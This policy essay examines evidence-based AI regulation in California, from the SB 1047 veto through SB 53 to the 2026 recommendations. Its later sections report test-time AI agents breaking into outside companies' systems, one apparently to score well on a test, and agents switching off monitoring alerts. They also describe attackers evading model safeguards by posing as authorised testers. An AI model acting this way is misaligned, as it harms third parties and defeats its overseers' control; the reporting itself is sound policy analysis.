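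Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may have different motives. They note that many developers have published safety frameworks specifying which test results would trigger precautions, but "only time will bear out" whether the developers follow them. OpenAI had also publicly rated its own o1 models a medium risk for biological threats, roughly the opposite of what the tobacco companies did. But a company that discloses one risk can still keep quiet about another. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

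### How common are false alarms?

Most collections of historical cases have a built-in bias. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) examines when the first credible warning of each hazard came and what regulators then did. Those are sensible questions, but warnings that came true look more credible in hindsight. The agency had also invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none it thought suitable.

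Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, went looking for such examples. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. A case passed their test only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk wasn't real. They relied on international scientific panels where they could, then on national ones, then on their own reading of the research. The full list, in a 2013 chapter by Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, breaks down like this:

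| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The science was still undecided | 32 |
| The government never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four cases were saccharin, food irradiation, a corn disease that the US government expected to return in 1971, and swine flu in 1976. Only the first two involved restrictions on a product. Officials responded to the corn disease by having farmers plant extra corn, and to swine flu by trying to vaccinate the whole country.

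The swine flu episode is the most instructive. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 flu, and one died. President Gerald Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate all Americans. About 40 million had received the vaccine when officials suspended the program because of reports of a rare nerve disease among the vaccinated, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but officials thought distributing it would then take too long. The suggestion resembles the AI laws whose restrictions begin only when a model crosses a threshold. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was wrong given what people knew at the time, since an epidemic might have killed millions.

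Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that the reviewers called many risks real without proof of harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. The list supports him in places. For example, it counts monosodium glutamate, a flavoring that US regulators consider safe, as a real risk. The Scientific Alliance, in an essay published by Cambridge Network, called the review political and the "high confidence" test subjective. It also unfairly accused the reviewers of leaving open whether the measles vaccine causes autism. The reviewers cited large studies that found no link, and they excluded the case because no government had restricted the vaccine.

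Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The 32 undecided cases matter most. Of the 77 cases left after excluding the 11 alarms on which no government acted, 4 were false alarms, or 5 percent. If all 32 undecided cases also turned out to be false alarms, the share would rise to 47 percent.

The reviewers started from accusations rather than a random sample of rules, so neither figure measures the error rate of precautionary rules in general. Recombinant DNA isn't on the list, for example, though the 1976 guidelines may well fit the definition. The reviewers' conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers goes too far, because they never counted missed dangers in the same way. They do show that many of the critics' favorite examples were poor. Ozone depletion is on the list because of a 1994 book, published seven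 years after the Montreal Protocol, though the European Environment Agency had used it as an example of acting too late.

### Which cases resemble AI?

How much regulators can learn by waiting depends on how the harm arrives. Smoking killed people every year, so researchers could count deaths and compare smokers with nonsmokers. The catastrophes in SB 1047 would provide no such data beforehand. In that respect AI is closer to recombinant DNA in 1974, when experts could describe how a disaster might happen but none had occurred. It is also like the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues note that this record helped engineers discount warnings. Nine successful flights, however, rule out only a failure rate above about 28 percent.

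In 1974, chemists could explain how CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and later measurements could test their explanation. AI researchers have no such theory of catastrophic harm, so comparing SB 1047 to the Montreal Protocol makes the case for the bill look stronger than it is.

AI differs in pace and geography from pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, the success stories that Bommasani and colleagues add to their main cases. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. Bommasani and colleagues think society has only a fraction of that time for AI. A state can also inspect the buildings and cars within its borders, and drivers can protect themselves by wearing seat belts, but people cannot opt out of an AI-assisted epidemic.

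Vermeer puts most weight on whether there is something physical to control. In the early 1960s President John F. Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, partly because of controls on nuclear material, which is scarce and hard to hide. Vermeer suggests that similar controls might suit AI that needs huge computing clusters, while the approach taken to genetic engineering might suit AI that is dangerous but widely accessible. SB 1047 covered models that could move from the first category to the second. Training one would have taken more than $100 million of computing, which is hard to hide, but after a developer published the weights, controlling the copies would have been as difficult as controlling encryption software.

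## Can regulation produce the evidence it needs?

Tobacco companies kept their most damaging research private until lawsuits forced them to release it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper and colleagues think that legislators who wait for evidence about AI face a similar problem, because the companies that build the models also run most of the tests, hold the usage records and decide what to publish. They conclude that a lack of evidence can be a reason to pass a law, as long as the law makes developers reveal more.

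### Why the evidence may not turn up by itself

According to Casper and colleagues, the published evidence is biased as well as scarce. A company that runs twenty safety tests can publish only the fifteen that went well. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can count how often a chatbot gives instructions for making a poison, but nobody has a good way to measure how public debate changes when millions of people ask chatbots for opinions.

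Fear of lawsuits makes the problem worse because it gives companies a reason not to write down dangers when they have no duty to do so. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may help the other side "when a lawsuit arises". In a California case about the Ford Pinto, decided on appeal in 1981, evidence of what Ford knew about the car's fuel tank helped a burned teenager win millions of dollars in punitive damages.

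Casper and colleagues' answer depends on the distinction between substantive and process regulation. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a required nutrition label is process regulation. They accept weak evidence as a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with process rules.

Requiring a company to register a harmless model does less damage than banning it, because registration only adds paperwork, while a ban deprives the public of a useful product. Casper and colleagues defend cost and computing thresholds in the same way, arguing that a crude threshold is tolerable when crossing it only leads to paperwork. That defense covers only part of SB 1047, whose threshold also determined who was subject to the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk.

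### The 15 objectives

Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives that a legislature could adopt without first agreeing on which AI risks are serious. Two of them would give governments more information. A public institute would research risks and evaluate systems, and developers would register their frontier models, including any they never release.

Most of the others are about documentation. Developers would record each model's scale and intended uses, their own risk assessments, plans for reducing risks, security measures, computing use, shutdown procedures and what they observe after release. An independent assessor would also examine the risks and report its methods, its findings and how much access it had.

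Documents can lack substance, so several objectives would open them to scrutiny. Developers would give full copies to the authorities and redacted copies to the public. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. The law would protect employees who report violations, and developers would have to report serious incidents promptly. The remaining objective is to label AI-generated content, which helps investigators trace where it came from.

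Casper and colleagues expect this combination to change behavior even without a rule on what developers may build. Once a company has recorded a danger in a file that a court can read, ignoring it becomes expensive. But the prospect of a court reading the file also gives the company a reason to record dangers vaguely. The scheme will probably work only if the law specifies what the records must contain and someone outside the company checks them.

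### How much of this was in SB 1047?

The final text of SB 1047 contained seven of the 15 objectives and parts of six more. In the table, "evidence" marks duties that would have given outsiders or the developer itself new information, "conduct" marks duties to act in a certain way, and "liability" marks legal consequences.

| Objective | In SB 1047? | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI institute | Partly: a board to approve rules, not to do research | Evidence |
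| Register of models | Partly: compliance statements to the attorney general | Evidence |
| Basic facts and intended uses | No | |
| Internal risk assessment | Yes, before release | Evidence |
| Independent risk assessment | Partly: a yearly audit of compliance | Evidence |
| Plan for reducing risks | Yes, the safety protocol | Evidence and conduct |
| Monitoring after release | Partly: a yearly reassessment | Evidence |
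| Record of security measures | Partly: mainly a duty to secure the model | Conduct |
| Record of computing used | Partly: large computing clusters kept customer records | Evidence |
| Shutdown procedures | Yes, plus the ability to carry them out | Evidence and conduct |
| Access to documents | Yes: redacted for the public, full for the attorney general | Evidence |
| Comparison with other developers in court | Yes | Liability |
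| Labels on AI content | No | |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Evidence |
| Incident reports | Yes, within 72 hours | Evidence |
| *Not on the list:* ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | Conduct |
| *Not on the list:* fines | Yes | Liability |

None of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues surveyed in February 2025 let courts compare developers' documents in this way. The European Union had fully met nine of the 15 objectives and partly met five. The US federal government had met only one, by having an AI institute, and had proposed parts of two others.

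By the standard of Casper and colleagues, Newsom's complaint about evidence was a fair argument against the release ban but a poor one against most of the other duties, which would have supplied some of the evidence he wanted. He couldn't sign only those duties into law, because a California governor can strike out individual spending items but must otherwise accept or reject a bill whole. But he could have asked legislators to remove the ban while they were still amending the bill.

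The veto delayed some of this evidence and prevented the rest. SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025, a year before SB 53, the transparency law that Newsom signed in 2025. That extra year might have produced little evidence, since few models were above the threshold. The bigger loss was the independent audits that SB 1047 would have required from 2026, because SB 53 doesn't require any. California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that neither requires developers to hire one.

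### The 2025 article in *Science*

The researchers who had asked for a "high evidentiary standard" in 2024 moved toward the same position. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in July 2025, has twenty authors. Seventeen of them, including Li, had co-written the 2024 article. The other three were Chayes and Cuéllar, who had led Newsom's expert group with Li, and Scott Singer, a lead writer of the group's report.

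In the new article, the researchers urge governments to use policy to produce evidence faster. They do not demand a high standard of evidence. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said the purpose was "to avoid being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence".

One proposal is for governments to require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public. Another is to test models before release, with outside testers who disclose who paid them and how much time they had, and to collect reports of harm afterward. A third is to give independent researchers legal protection. Testing a model's safeguards often means trying to break them, which violates many companies' terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

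These proposals overlap with roughly half of the 15 objectives. The *Science* article also cites Casper and colleagues when it warns that people have misused evidence-based policy. Casper and colleagues had thanked Bommasani and Dawn Song, who are listed first and last on the 2024 article, for discussions.

Casper and colleagues would let governments *require* independent assessments, while the *Science* article recommends that governments *incentivize* testing. The article also recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk and avoid relying entirely on training compute or cost to decide whom a rule covers. Casper and colleagues think such thresholds may be the only workable option until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

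Still, both groups now support laws that require developers to disclose more before the evidence of catastrophic risk is conclusive. That position is hard to reconcile with Newsom's proposal in the veto message that the state study AI first and regulate it afterward.

### The dispute over industry ties

Casper and colleagues had criticized five researchers for undisclosed industry ties. Joelle Pineau was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded AI or data companies, including World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues listed only the five researchers' academic and research posts, so a legislator would have taken Pineau for a McGill professor with no stake in the matter.

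In the *Science* article's long list of disclosures, Li, Stoica and Liang name their companies. The list also includes the industry ties of people whom Casper and colleagues hadn't mentioned. Sanjeev Arora worked part-time for Meta, Yejin Choi was a consultant to the chipmaker Nvidia, and Cuéllar sat on the board of Inflection AI.

The disclosures resolve the complaint about transparency, at least for 2025, but they don't show whether the ties had influenced anyone's views. All seventeen later asked for mandatory disclosure by major AI companies, which doesn't fit the idea that they were protecting the industry from regulation. The ties could still have had a milder influence, since someone with a stake in an AI company might support disclosure while avoiding stricter rules.

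People also keep moving between these roles. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, discloses that Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who had called SB 1047 premature and later advised on the Carnegie report, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor now works for Cal OES, the agency that receives SB 53's incident reports.

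### Rules that wait for a finding

Evidence is of little use if nobody has decided what to do with it. The *Science* article recommends if-then rules, which specify in advance which findings trigger which duties. Such rules are common in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. They save time and help people who disagree about the future agree on a law.

Suppose one legislator sees a 50 percent chance that a model will soon be able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen, while another sees a 5 percent chance. They probably won't agree to impose a $1 billion safeguard today, but they might agree to impose it if a model passes a particular test for this ability. The skeptic expects this to cost $50 million on average, and the worried legislator gets the safeguard if the danger appears.

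The test has to be good, though. In another invented example, a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. A safeguard costs $1 billion and prevents $5 billion of expected damage if the model is dangerous, so it is worth having only when the chance of danger is above 20 percent. Without further evidence, the state should leave the model alone. Now suppose that a test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and, by mistake, 20 percent of harmless ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

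(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.33

or 33 percent, which is enough to justify the safeguard. The result changes quickly if the test misses more of the dangerous models:

| Dangerous models the test catches | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Average gain per model from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | $180 million |
| 50% | 22% | $20 million |
| 40% | 18% | −$20 million |

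The gain is the damage prevented minus the cost of safeguards, not counting the cost of the test. With the weakest test, the state would do better without the rule. Models that recognize tests and change their behavior could make a good test perform more like the one in the bottom row. But a process rule that raised the test's catch rate from 50 percent to 90 percent would be worth up to $160 million per model, without limiting what anyone may build.

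SB 53 lets companies set the triggers themselves. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model is dangerous and what they will do if it is. A California State Assembly committee noted in July 2025 that the bill prescribed no particular standards for these frameworks.

### What have SB 53's incident reports shown?

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES, normally within 15 days. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and then checks what they say.

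The definition of an incident determines how much the state learns. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to report certain kinds of events that "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. For example, the final law counts the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, even though the reporting system is meant to warn of future harm.

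Mandatory reporting did badly in its first big test. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, reports that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener, who wrote both bills, told the news site Mission Local that the narrower law had been a mistake. SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the breach, though OpenAI could have disputed that the breach increased the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

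No results from the incident reports are public yet. From 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. The first is due on 1 January, according to the State of California's register, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The state's technology department must also advise the legislature each year on whether to update the law's definitions. Under SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds itself.

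The public can't request the individual reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that Cal OES may share them with the governor and legislators, but that companies may redact what they regard as trade secrets. Some confidentiality probably encourages candor, but it also leaves independent researchers, who would be good at finding patterns in the reports, with only the summaries.

### Does the paperwork cost too much?

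Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are much lighter than substantive ones and that the major developers have already promised to do much of the work. The direct costs look bearable. Ten compliance staff at $300,000 a year each would have added 3 percent to the $100 million computing bill for the cheapest model covered by SB 1047. SB 53 reserves its most demanding duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which the same team would cost less than 0.6 percent of revenue.

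The indirect burden is harder to dismiss, because the people best able to write a risk assessment are often the ones who would otherwise be reducing the risk. Nobody has measured how much of their time the reports take. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face breach, so the company evidently doesn't find the burden crushing.

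### Disclosure that changes nothing

Companies can publish a great deal without becoming safer, and it is easy to overrate disclosure. In 1998, Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on hygiene and made them display the grades. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie credited the grades with a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. In 2019, Daniel Ho, who also signed the *Science* article, and two colleagues found a similar fall in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. A huge salmonella outbreak had raised the earlier admissions across the region.

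The main readers of AI disclosures would be regulators, researchers and courts rather than diners, but they also need the power to respond. SB 53 requires companies to follow their published plans, but a company doesn't break the law simply by writing a weak one. This is a weakness of pure process regulation that Casper and colleagues don't fully overcome. SB 1047 addressed it by letting courts compare a developer's plan with those of its peers.

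### Will companies report their own failures?

A company that reports an incident risks bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If a company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that anyone will discover a hidden incident, the expected fine is at most $200,000, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. Underreporting also distorts the statistics. If the number of reports doubles, legislators won't know whether there were more incidents or companies reported a larger share of them.

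Some companies do disclose problems voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that Anthropic itself reported this to the government. However, the applications dated from May and August, and voluntary disclosure can't reveal what other companies have withheld.

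GovAI recommends requiring reports of near misses, including those during training and internal use, and independent investigations of the most serious ones. It also recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements that protect companies that report early and candidly. Under a similar arrangement in American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The system has collected more than a million reports since 1976.

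Employees can also reveal what a company withholds, but SB 53 protects fewer of the people who might do so than the vetoed bill, which also covered contractors and some unpaid advisers. SB 53's main protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department would take a bigger risk by reporting a cover-up. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

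### Can a state make companies talk?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but they are more suspicious of laws that make a company take a position on a controversial subject. Less than a month before the veto, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation.

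An AI developer could argue that a published estimate of catastrophic risk is also an opinion on a controversial subject. That argument is much weaker against a confidential report that a model left its test environment on a certain date. Of these duties, incident reporting therefore seems the most likely to survive a court challenge, and publishing risk assessments the least likely. SB 53 reduces the problem by letting developers choose their own methods and standards.

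### Do small rules grow into big ones?

Critics also fear that disclosure rules are a first step toward heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that this happens. They reply that the later rules would come from people persuaded by the evidence, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information.

California's rules look set to grow, as the critics predicted, and to grow quickly. On 18 November 2026, less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect, Newsom's office announced recommendations for safety standards set by the state and mandatory independent testing. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes a power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

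SB 53's reporting duty doesn't seem to have caused the calls for tougher rules, which would probably have come even without the law. Newsom's office pointed to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments, and GovAI found that the public had learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. Alondra Nelson, who had signed the 2024 article in favor of a high evidentiary standard, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations.

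## What evidence came after the veto, and what did California do with it?

Almost 26 months passed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the recommendations of November 2026, several of which are tougher than the bill. In that time, AI companies warned that their models might soon help beginners make biological weapons, hackers used AI against dozens of organizations, and AI agents broke into other companies' systems without anyone asking them to. The evidence of danger became much stronger, but there is still about as little evidence as in 2024 that any particular law would reduce it.

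### The companies' own warnings

Section 1.4 of the final California Report briefly describes what had changed since the veto. Bommasani and colleagues drew much of the section from the safety documents that AI companies publish about their own models.

The biology warnings had become more serious. In September 2024, OpenAI judged that o1-preview could help experts but could not enable non-experts to create a biological threat. Seven months later, in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known threats.

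Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google's "early warning" threshold for hacking, which the company sets below the level it considers dangerous so that it has time to prepare. Google thought a later version might reach the dangerous level within months.

Anthropic went furthest, releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under stricter safeguards that it calls ASL-3. These are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. They include more than 100 security measures, many of them to prevent theft of the model's weights, and software that screens conversations for weapons-related content. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 was that dangerous, though it had not concluded that it was.

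All of this is evidence of likely harm, and it comes from companies that chose their own tests and thresholds. A sceptic could say that AI companies enjoy sounding powerful. But Anthropic also accepted drawbacks, since the screening software uses extra computing and sometimes blocks harmless questions.

There was also some evidence that the screening software works. In early 2025 Anthropic ran 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get past the safety training of an older model, and 86 percent succeeded without the screening, compared with 4.4 percent with it. The effect is large, though Anthropic ran the test itself. The result supports the precaution more than a law, because Anthropic adopted the precaution without one.

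### Better at biology on paper than in the laboratory

The two uplift studies of early 2024 had found small and uncertain gains when people used AI to plan a biological attack. Newer models produced large gains. In a trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts scored the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25 percent, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, averaged 42 percent, and those who had Claude Opus 4 instead averaged 63 percent. The margins of error were wide, at 11 to 13 points.

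Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the added risk acceptable and that 5 times would not. Its result was close enough to the lower limit to concern the company. Those numbers are debatable, but they define what finding would trigger what response, which the veto message never did.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners who had AI with beginners who had only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biological weapons. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval, 2.6 to 6.9 times). Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards.

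Participants in these studies did no laboratory work, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners did. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models.

AI made no significant difference to the main result. About four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it.

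This is the best evidence so far that a lack of laboratory skill, rather than of information, stops most would-be attackers, but it is weak evidence that AI gives no help. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true completion rate with AI had reached about 22 percent, more than three times the rate without it. The models are also more than a year old. A legislator who read all three studies should have become more worried about AI's knowledge of biology, but less than the written test scores alone would suggest.

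### What hackers did with AI

For cyberattacks, there is evidence of harm that has already happened. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

Three months later, Anthropic disclosed a campaign by hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state. They had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers had evaded the model's safeguards by posing as employees of a security firm running authorized tests.

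The marginal risk here is hard to measure. The attackers in the second case relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools, so AI mainly saved them labor, but labor is a large part of what limits hackers. Claude also sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work. Neither case came close to a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it.

Evidence about biological misuse is much harder to judge. *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom signed in September 2026, refers to "multiple instances of apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons". It gives no number, identifies no case and doesn't specify how far anyone got. Such attempts would show that some people have the motive, which the 2024 tests couldn't measure, but not that AI had made those people any more capable.

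### AI agents that attacked on their own

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers.

The agent was taking a test of hacking ability, and it seems to have attacked Hugging Face to do well. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," the security researcher Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Woodward considers this cheating rather than rebellion. He may be right about why the agent did it, but Hugging Face still had an intruder in its systems, and SB 1047's clause on models acting with limited human oversight didn't require malice.

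Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organizations. The incidents went back to April. One model got into a production database. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026).

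Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a company that ran 1,000 such tests a day would have an incident roughly every seven weeks. The rate is weak evidence of how these models would behave elsewhere, because it depended on a mistake. Anthropic had told the models that the environments were sealed, but a misconfiguration had left the environments connected to the internet.

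In the autumn, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) covered a further batch of test incidents at Anthropic. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

Ziosi and colleagues write that once-hypothetical risks have become "serious, documented concerns". That is plainly true of unauthorized hacking by AI agents but not yet of mass casualties, and the damage in these incidents was small. The incidents matter mostly as near misses, which are evidence of likely harm, and as a test of the companies' precautions. Two leading developers had relied on isolation to contain dangerous experiments, and it failed at both.

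### California's timetable

| Date | Event | Days since the veto |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2025 | The expert group publishes the California Report | 261 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | 365 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | 459 |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach | 660 |
| 18 September 2026 | Newsom signs Executive Order N-9-26 | 719 |
| 18 November 2026 | The state publishes its recommendations | 780 |

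Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto and 104 days after the California Report came out. The law drew on the report and on the developers' warnings from that spring. The Chinese hacking campaign did not influence the law, because Anthropic didn't disclose it until November.

The second round went faster. Newsom signed his order 59 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the recommendations came 61 days later. None of them is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, and Newsom leaves office in January.

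### What the September order requires

The order gives instructions to state agencies and imposes no duties on AI companies. Its firm requirements concern two laws that Newsom had signed earlier that month. By 1 May 2027 the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria and application procedures for "independent verification organizations", private bodies with the expertise to assess AI models for safety risks. By 1 December 2027 it must prepare for the second law, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

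Everything that made headlines is in the part that only asks for advice. The order gave the agency until 16 November to consult national experts and report on four possible changes to the law:

- verification organizations would work inside the large developers' laboratories and audit them periodically;
- they would also check the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies must file;
- frontier models would need a "kill switch", which an outside organization would test on an ongoing basis;
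- the incidents that companies must report would include a range of cases in which they lose control of a model.

Newsom asked for advice on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of these changes. That is a better question than the one in his veto message because it is about whether the changes would work.

An answer in 59 days could hardly rest on new experiments, though. Newsom named four outside experts on 23 September, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), which left them less than eight weeks. One was Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins who had argued for years that governments should license private bodies to check AI companies. Her expertise was an obvious reason to ask her, but she was unlikely to conclude that such licensing was a bad idea.

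### How much of SB 1047 came back?

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, describes the order as a "change of tune", since several of the measures had been in the bill he vetoed. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters story, lists the November recommendations in detail. Side by side, the measures look like this:

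| Measure | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Order (September 2026) | Recommendations (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | None | Study a kill switch | Developer must show it can; state may order it in an emergency |
| Independent checks | Yearly audit from 2026 | None | Study auditors inside laboratories | Testing at every stage by licensed auditors |
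| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Normally within 15 days | Study a wider definition | Within 48 hours, wider definition |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, some unpaid advisers | Mainly safety staff | Not mentioned | Add contractors and former employees |
| Safety standards | Company writes its own plan; courts judge whether its care was reasonable | Company writes and follows its own plan | Study outside checks of the plans | State sets minimum standards |
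| Limits on conduct | No release at "unreasonable risk" | None | None | State may cap the use of AI to design its successors |

The recommendations in the November column are stricter than SB 1047 in most rows. The bill let companies decide when to shut a model down, while the recommendations would let the state order it. The recommendations also propose a cap on AI that designs AI, and the bill had nothing like it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, welcomed the proposal but hadn't expected the recommendations to include it, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of praise for the recommendations.

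Bullock points out that the recommendations leave the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors. An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The state's experts suggest that officials could assign auditors to companies, which would help. But *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (News From The States, 2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning what AI evaluators do and where their work can go wrong, so there is no record yet to show whether mandatory audits reduce risk.

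### The reasons Newsom gave

The order's preamble cites the apparent attempts to make bioweapons and the AI agents that defeated security measures and hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". It mentions calls by the public and AI company leaders for slower development and stricter rules, and it blames the president and Congress for failing to act.

Newsom cited evidence in the sense that he pointed to real events, but he cited no study of them, named no company and estimated no risk. The order's only figure about AI, California's share of the leading AI companies, is repeated from the veto message. In the preamble, he also praises the 2025 expert report as "empirical, science-based analysis", but he doesn't mention SB 1047 or the veto, or use the word "trajectory".

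The press release for the November recommendations again cites the agents' break-ins and adds growing concern about AI that improves itself. In it, Newsom says that California "isn't waiting until it is too late" (Governor of California, 18 November). The proposed cap on self-improving AI fits that description, because the argument for it is a forecast and no disaster of this kind has happened. The strict interpretation of his veto message, that regulation must wait for observed harm, would have ruled out the cap, so it was no longer his position by late 2026, if it ever had been.

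### Did policy follow the evidence or the alarm?

Newsom's supporters can make a good case for how he acted over these two years. He asked experts for advice and signed a law that built on it within four months of receiving it. No one had yet publicly reported an AI agent hacking a company by itself, so he kept his promise not to wait for a catastrophe. When more alarming evidence emerged, he asked for stronger measures and for an opinion on whether they would work.

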